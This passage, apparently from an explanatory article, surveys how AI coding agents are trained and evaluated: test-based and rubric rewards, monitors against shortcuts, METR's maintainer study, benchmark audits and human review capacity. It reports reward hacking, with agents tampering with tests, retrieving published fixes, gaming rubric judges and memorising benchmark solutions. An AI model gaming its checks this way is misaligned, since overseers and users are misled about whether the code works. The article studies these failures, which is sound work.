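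The Qwen Team also trained a model on feedback from the people who had asked for the work, using about 125,000 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at their company. An AI judge labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral, and noted whether complaints were fair. Apart from the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next task. A model trained towards work the engineers liked and away from work they rejected had a 28.1% success rate on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model trained only to imitate the sessions.

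The engineers' replies are a more faithful signal than the thumbs-up buttons that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the engineers could run the code and many of their complaints were about mistakes in it. But the replies came from experienced staff at one company, and the signal depends on how well an AI judge interpreted them.

### Shortcuts past the tests

In the Qwen Team's main experiments on software repair, tests determined the reward. The problems came from real pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). An agent received a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and had to fix the fault. The team used a set of tests only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

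That requirement does not guarantee that the tests match the request. Some descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests checked for something the description never mentioned. The team used an AI judge to filter out problems with either fault. When checked against human labels, the judge was better at recognising unclear descriptions than mismatched tests. Faulty problems were much more common among those the model never solved, so the model sometimes failed repeatedly because the problem was faulty. Training on the filtered set improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

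An agent can also pass well-matched tests without solving the problem, by finding the published fix, changing the tests or writing code that works only for the cases it can see. After the team removed some of these opportunities, for example by deleting later versions of the code from its history, runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average. Runs in which it retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all runs.

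To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a *behaviour monitor*, a program that searches the record of each run for suspicious actions and reduces the reward when it finds one. During training, an AI reviewer examined samples of recent runs, and the team updated the monitor to detect any new shortcut that recurred. On average across three software repair benchmarks, models trained without the monitor passed with a detected shortcut in 28.57% of runs and with none detected in 40.22%. For models trained with the monitor, these figures were 0.56% and 60.53%.

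| Benchmark | Passes with a detected shortcut | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The last column shows the sum of the other two, and this sum fell on every benchmark. Someone who compared the two models only by their test pass rates would have chosen the one that relied on shortcuts.

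Clean passes rose because the monitored model had far fewer flagged runs, 1.3% compared with 37.8% for the unmonitored model. The rise does not show that the monitored model became better at repairing software. Among runs with no detected shortcut, about 65% passed without monitoring and 61% with it. Some flagged runs may also have reached a correct fix that did not depend on the shortcut.

The same monitor supplied the penalty in training and the definition of a clean pass, so a model that learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would look clean. Updating the list reduces this risk, but people would have to read a sample of the supposedly clean runs to find out how many shortcuts the monitor misses. Reading these runs is slower than reading the final code, but people would not need to read the whole training set.

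### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the checker along with the model. Their best evidence is the training run without the monitor. The tests stayed the same and the pass rate could stay high, but the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training. The tests had given useful guidance earlier, but they began to reward the wrong behaviour as the model changed.

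The experiment tested one model on one kind of task. It also compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it does not show how much the updates contributed. To test the broader claim, researchers would have to apply an unchanged checker to a series of increasingly strong models and compare it with a checker they kept improving. The paper lists training the evaluator and the model together as future work.

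The rest of the case is an argument that any practical checker is a substitute for what the user wants, and that a model trained hard enough on the substitute will exploit the differences. This is persuasive for software, because requests rarely specify everything the user wants. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide every interesting question about what programs do. This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it does not imply that a given checker gets worse as models improve.

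A fixed reward can also stop working when the problems become too easy for the model. Once all 16 attempts at a problem pass, the formula gives them all an advantage of zero, so the problem no longer contributes to training, even if the checker is flawless. Switching to harder problems fixes this, and the checker can stay the same.

Some fixed checks remain accurate as models improve. The correct answer to a competition problem does not change when a stronger model attempts it, and R1-Zero kept improving on AIME problems through thousands of training steps that used answer matching. A proof assistant is stricter still because it checks every step of a formal proof. The Qwen Team's claim is therefore plausible where the checker covers only part of what people want, but it is too broad as a rule for all rewards.

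### Scoring with a list of criteria

Most questions have no answer key or test suite. *Rubric-based rewards* extend RLVR to them by replacing the single check with a list of criteria, much like a teacher's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 1.0 to telling the patient to seek emergency care, 0.7 to asking how long the pain has lasted, and 0.3 to using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. With a single criterion, such as matching a known answer, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

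Rubrics can also cover what an exact check leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes maths rubrics that penalise unsound steps even when the final answer is right. An evaluator who disagrees with a rubric score can see which criterion caused the disagreement, which is not possible with a single approval score.

Choosing criteria, weighting them and deciding whether an answer meets them brings back human judgment, but Gunjal and colleagues gave much of this work to AI models. One model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, and another, GPT-4o-mini, judged the outputs during training. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

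| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A single score from an AI judge | 23.9% |
| A single score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The AI-written rubrics worked about as well as the human ones, but only when the model that wrote them had a reference answer. Expert knowledge still helped, but it came from the reference answers, so nobody had to write a rubric for each question. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This worked better than adding up criteria with fixed weights, but it made the score harder to trace to individual criteria.

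GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the study's main comparison, so part of the improvement there may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern on the study's multiple-choice science test, because each question has a known answer. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on that test by up to 7% relative to training on a single score.

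A model can exploit a rubric by getting the judge to credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that gave high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was missing. A model can also exploit a rubric by meeting every criterion while still writing a poor answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a stronger judge solves the problem. It trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three leading AI models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Judging the rubric's criteria more accurately did not make up for what the rubric left out. The comparison shows that rubric scores and overall AI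 judgments can differ sharply, but because no doctors took part, it doesn't establish which answers were better for patients.

Adding more rules to an AI evaluator's instructions does not reliably improve its judgments. When the Qwen Team had an AI evaluator choose the best of up to four programs, successive revisions of its instructions raised its agreement with the programs' original tests from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a further version with long lists of prohibitions lowered it to 59.6%.

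Other remedies change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, reported that rubrics updated during training did better than fixed rubrics written by people and reduced reward hacking at high scores. This result supports the Qwen Team's case for changing the checker as the model changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some criteria at each training step so the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

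To detect reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger AI judge from a different model family. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge stands in for a gold label (the best available verdict), although the paper notes that its scores are not ground truth. If the model learned a trick that inflated both judges' scores equally, the gap would not grow.

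## Code that passes its tests, and what reviewers still find

Code that passes a test works on one chosen input, but a reviewer still has other things to check. For example, a clinic wants a function that reports whether two appointments overlap, and an AI system writes this one:

```python
def overlaps(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    return start1 <= start2 < end1 or start1 < end2 <= end1
```

The function checks whether the second appointment starts or ends during the first. The clinic's programmer tests it on three pairs of appointments, and it passes. It gives the wrong answer for a fourth pair, which the programmer did not think of.

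| First appointment | Second appointment | Do they overlap? | Function's answer | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 10–12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10–12 | 9–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–10 | 11–12 | No | No | Yes |
| 10–11 | 9–12 | Yes | No | No |

In the fourth pair, the second appointment starts before the first and ends after it. Neither its start nor its end falls inside the first appointment, so the function misses the overlap and the clinic may book two patients for overlapping times.

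A fourth test would catch this mistake, but some faults would go undetected however many tests this function had. To keep the function short, the AI system may have changed the time format that the whole clinic uses, which breaks the billing program. It may have written a second version of an existing function, so that a programmer who later corrects one copy leaves the other wrong. It may also have solved the wrong problem. If the clinic has two doctors and wants to avoid double-booking either of them, appointments with different doctors can overlap.

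### What project maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in the Qwen Team's experiments, uses tests to score AI agents on 500 real software faults from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped to select the faults, with three developers reviewing each one. As in the Qwen Team's training, an agent gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code. It cannot see the tests. Some of them check the repair itself. Others are *regression tests*, which pass on the old code and should still pass after the repair, so they detect some kinds of damage to the rest of the program.

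In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these tests with the judgement of *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged. METR did not reveal who had written each change, although the maintainers may have remembered some of the previously merged ones or recognised an AI system's style.

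METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they would in real life, with two exceptions. They could not run automated tests, because these no longer worked with such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since the agents hadn't been asked to write any. METR counted every AI change that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject.

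The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Many of the objections must have been small, because the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's merge rate by it. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

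On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as hard on good AI changes as on the human ones, and that they never accepted a bad change. The second assumption is generous to the agents. In the terms used earlier, where t is the share of good changes that evaluators accept and f is the false positive rate, the share of good changes is

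p = (merge rate − f) / (t − f)

With a merge rate of 34%, t = 68% and f = 0, p is 50%, as in METR's calculation. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of the bad changes, p would be 41%. METR could not measure f because it had no verdict more authoritative than the maintainers'. The study therefore measures how far tests and maintainers disagree, but not how many errors maintainers miss.

### Why they rejected changes, and whether the gap is growing

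The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- *Code quality*: the code was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- *Damage to other code*: the change fixed the fault but broke something else.
- *Core functionality*: the change did not fix the fault, or had bugs of its own.

Code can be rejected for poor quality even if the tests were right about how it behaves. The other two reasons for rejection are more serious because they describe faults that the tests should ideally have caught. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of core functionality. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study, also found that code could pass most of a project's tests and still be wrong. Researchers compared AI-written code with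 the human version of 212 changes and traced by hand what the AI-written code would do with relevant inputs.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the fault. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed, and the maintainers rejected them only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

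If test scores rise faster than merge rates, tests become a worse guide to whether code will be merged as models improve. METR found some evidence for this, but it depends heavily on which models and projects the calculation includes. The numbers in brackets in the table below are standard errors, which indicate each estimate's uncertainty.

| Calculation | Gap between test score and merge rate, in points | Change in the gap per year, in points |
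|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at their release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, so it is a solid result. The trend is much less certain, because it is smaller and not statistically significant when METR includes only the best models of their time, and it reverses for scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the large gap for pytest may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

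METR also expressed the gap in terms of *time horizon*, the time a person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the change, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Reviewers in a working project would also have automated tests. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, points out that even a tenfold gap can close quickly when capabilities double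 every few months. Nobody has repeated the study with the newer models, so the size of today's gap is unknown.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. METR's maintainers looked at 31 AI changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This suggests that the tests rarely reject valid changes, but the sample was small and METR did not choose it at random.

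OpenAI found many more such cases by looking at the problems where they were most likely. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems:

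- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of the original repair that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make part of pylint read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The original solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests require a function with that name. The task description does not mention the name, so a solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests check its behaviour.

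In one benchmark task from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests covered more than the task description did. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the description covers only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only problems that a capable model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the total would be higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. METR's one case in 27 is compatible with the audit, because METR did not pick out problems that models kept failing. If the tests reject more good code than METR assumed, the maintainers would have accepted some of the changes that METR counted as failures, and the true gap would be somewhat smaller.

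The audit also found that some of the solutions were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not mention. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. A pass on such a problem may show only that the model has memorized the published fix.

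### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It then audited the 731 public tasks of that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

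- AI agents inspected each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original solution before they looked at the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

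OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some of the flaws let bad code through. The engineers chose low-coverage tests, which can accept an incomplete repair, as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The AI agents made the audit cheaper but were less likely than the engineers to notice that a test had left something out.

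The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. The engineers counted fewer sound tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. The model may have passed broken tasks by getting an incomplete repair past a weak test, guessing an unstated requirement, or remembering the original solution.

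OpenAI has an interest in these results, because both benchmarks score its models and flawed tests can excuse their failures. However, the audits also reported that an OpenAI model had memorised solutions, and the second audit reversed OpenAI's earlier advice. Anyone can check the pylint and sympy examples against the projects' public code. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although its published error estimate is lower than the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. Independent engineers have not yet recounted the broken tasks in either benchmark.

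These audits matter to reviewers as well as to people who compare models. The tests came from real pull requests, and their writers wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others. A reviewer who uses a project's existing tests to judge an AI system's different fix may therefore reject working code. To find out whether the code or the test is at fault, the reviewer has to read both.

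### How often programmers spot an error

Tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code, so much depends on how well people judge the code itself. No controlled experiment from 2026 seems to measure how often skilled reviewers catch planted errors in code written by recent models. Several studies come close, but each lacks at least one of these features.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer in more complex code, but the distance their eyes jumped between points suggested that they did not read them more closely. The researchers deliberately did not score how many faults the reviewers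 found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) planted bugs in AI-written code across 2,636 work sessions, but the people looking for them were students on a course.

A larger experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), asked 385 developers whether to accept small revisions to code. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. It made no clear difference whether a revision was labeled as written by a person or by an AI system. This suggests that a training method that leads a model to write more complex code could raise the false positive rate, even if reviewers know that an AI system wrote the code.

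*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed error rates. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged *assertions*, short statements in code about what must be true of a function's result. Some researchers hope people could check an AI system's assertions instead of reading all its code, because assertions are much shorter. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and an assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct.

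The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better. They took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake, so some of the misses may have come from stopping too soon.

The function with the largest difference returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion left the repeats in, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1], although the function correctly returns [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. In follow-up interviews, programmers often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when a requirement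 is missing, but it doesn't help when every requirement seems to be there and one is subtly wrong.

Plain-English explanations did not improve the programmers' accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no explanation, although this difference was not formally tested. Incomplete explanations also made the programmers significantly more confident. AI systems usually explain the code they write, and these results are a reason not to treat the explanation as evidence that the code is right.

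These error rates may not apply to a maintainer who reviews a change by a current agent. The assertions came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judging a line of logic differs from reviewing a change to a familiar project. Participants also faced no consequences for mistakes.

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. For AI changes, 55.2% would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human changes. They also said they relied less on test coverage for AI changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI change and 19.4% would block a human one. But these are self-reports, and reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment did not read more closely when they saw an AI label.

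AI reviewers still miss bugs that people catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed more than 20% of the bugs that people had found and fixed. They did worse on large pull requests that mixed several kinds of change.

### Evaluators who cannot read the code

Many people who use AI-written code never look at it. A sales manager may ask an AI system to analyze last year's figures, and the system writes a program, runs it and describes the results. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether such people can find flaws from the description alone.

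The researchers recruited marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. Ten took part in the first survey, and each assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the analyses, and the researchers corrected its descriptions where they didn't match the code. Every analysis had at least one flaw in its approach, and many of these flaws could lead to a bad business decision.

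A highlighted note on every task warned participants that the AI system often made mistakes, and the three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Participants also had to restate the method in their own words before looking for problems. Even so, they did not consistently detect any flaw. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the dangerous ones.

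Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain this. Most participants failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, which marketing professionals know about. Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. They also criticised some things that were right, such as using more data to build a model than to test it. Because every analysis was flawed, the study could not measure how often people would reject a sound one.

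In a second survey, 18 new participants saw descriptions in a clearer format. Half of the descriptions set out the analysis in separate steps, and the other half also listed two alternatives for each step. The separate steps were most helpful for spotting one simple flaw. The AI system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. With separate steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed this, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When the description also listed alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed.

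Alternatives seemed to help with other tasks. On four of the eight, people who saw them found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives listed. Virk and Liu suggest that the lists may have prompted people to think harder. On three more technical tasks, the alternatives seemed to distract people from simpler problems.

With groups of nine or ten, differences of this size could be due to chance. The second survey also used newly written analyses, so more than the format had changed. The clearest result is that even with warnings and a bonus, people did not reliably evaluate work they could not inspect. Several participants asked for charts and concrete forecasts instead of statistical measures. A sales manager could compare a forecast with actual sales without knowing the code, but the study did not test whether this would help people find more flaws.

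## More code than people have time to review

An AI agent can write a change to a program in minutes, and a team can run several agents at once, but its reviewers have no more time than before. Even if each change is as easy to judge as it used to be, the reviewers may not be able to get through them all.

Suppose a team has 25 hours a week for review and spends half an hour on each change. It can review 50 changes a week and receives 30, so the reviewers read everything and have ten hours to spare. Then the developers start using agents, and the team receives 60 changes a week. Once there is more work than time,

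weekly growth of the backlog = changes received − (hours available / hours per change)

The backlog grows by 10 changes a week, so after ten weeks 100 changes are waiting, which is two weeks of reviewing. To stop the growth, the reviewers have to cut their time per change from 30 minutes to 25, and to clear the backlog they have to cut it further.

Faster reading makes the reviews less reliable. Suppose one change in five is wrong, and reviewers accept 20% of the wrong ones when they spend 30 minutes on each change. In the simplest version of the effort curve given earlier, halving the time doubles the false positive rate, so cutting the time to 25 minutes raises the rate to 24%. The team used to merge 1.2 wrong changes a week (30 × 0.2 × 0.2) and now merges about 2.9 (60 × 0.2 × 0.24). Most of the increase comes from the number of changes, since the team would merge 2.4 wrong ones a week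 even if reviewers still accepted only 20% of them.

The team can also put more people on review, or merge some changes without a human review.

### A company that doubled its output

One company put more people on code review and also let more changes through without human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company, a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

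In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The increase gave reviewers more to review whatever its cause, and AI may not account for all of it. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

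The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also lengthened from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer grew even faster than the number of pull requests.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, so these percentages imply roughly the following numbers of pull requests.

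| Human review | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with written comments rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Among individual reviewers, the median commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If written comments are a sign of careful review, each person did about as much careful review as before, and most of the extra code did not receive it. But a reviewer may also read a change closely and approve it without comment because they have nothing to add.

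Pull requests that did get comments from a person also took longer. Before the increase, one in ten of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The delay across all pull requests shrank sooner because more of them got no comments from a person. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

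### Whether the quality held

While human review became thinner, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. (To *revert* a change is to undo it after merging.) The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped only from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient reviewer also merges more. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after people have started to use the code, but they too depend on someone noticing the fault:

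revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of those faults that people notice × share of noticed faults that the team fixes by reverting

In a hypothetical example, 10% of merged changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faulty ones. The team reverts 40% of the changes they notice and repairs the rest, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% but people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%.

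He and colleagues looked for further signs of hidden faults by checking what developers did after a merge. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers did not know which files each change affected, and they counted only fixes by the same developer. They estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

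The flat revert rate makes a large increase in obvious failures unlikely, because users complain about crashes whether or not anyone reviewed the code. It is much weaker evidence about rare bugs, or about the kind of poor code that METR's maintainers rejected even though it passed the tests. He and colleagues similarly see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out slower damage.

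### What reviewers say about their work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large, unnamed multinational software company how their work had changed. The four researchers, three of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the company.

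The survey had 2,590 usable respondents, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished it. Most questions about change over time went to a few hundred of them. Of the 322 who answered questions about their role, 71% said their reviews had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent (14% disagreed), and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem (15% disagreed).

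Interviewees gave different reasons for the move towards design. Some said that AI tools now caught small mistakes before a person saw the code, which left more time for larger questions. Others said they could no longer read everything. Among respondents, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% said it had become easier. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty. When asked about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said they did this more often and 19% said they did it less often. One interviewee said that the people who wrote the code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

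Reviewers can also learn less from the author than they used to. Several interviewees had decided how closely to read a change partly by who wrote it, because an experienced colleague's code usually worked. The author's experience is a poor guide if the author has not read what the agent wrote. In the survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain a change more often than before, and 26% said less often. However, written descriptions of changes seem to have improved. Only 20% said descriptions lacked necessary context more often than before, and 47% said less often.

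These are all self-reports, and none measures how many errors reviewers missed. The response rate was also so low that the people who answered may differ from those who did not. Developers with a grievance about reviewing had a reason to take part, and the busiest reviewers may not have had time.

Hurried reviews could also make later ones harder, because people learn how a program works by reviewing changes to it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose this feedback loop as a hypothesis for others to test, based on blog posts and forum discussions. Newman and colleagues' survey does not settle the question, since 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreed.

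### Reviews and reverts in open-source projects

Human review became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied, but it seems to have become more common for agents' code in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Agarwal and colleagues report that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the figure for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

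This improvement depends on what counts as a review. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. That developer did not write the code and may judge it fairly, but may also still have the misunderstanding that led to a wrong request. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More changes can get a review even as each review becomes more superficial.

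In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 of the agents' pull requests, each with at least one human comment. Projects merged 364 of them, and 79.1% of those showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. Either the changes were already good enough or the reviewers missed what was wrong with them, and the records don't show which.

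Rejection doesn't reliably indicate bad code either. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejected changes had visible technical faults. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work, and the remaining 33.1% had no stated reason. Anyone who treats a project's decision as the correct label for the code's quality will therefore misclassify many changes.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted how many merged changes were reverted within 90 days. The changes dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and the human-written ones came from projects that also used agents. The table shows the revert rates alongside Peralta and colleagues' figures for the share of merged changes in which a reviewer requested revisions or edited the code.

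| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Reviewer requested revisions or edited the code (Peralta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
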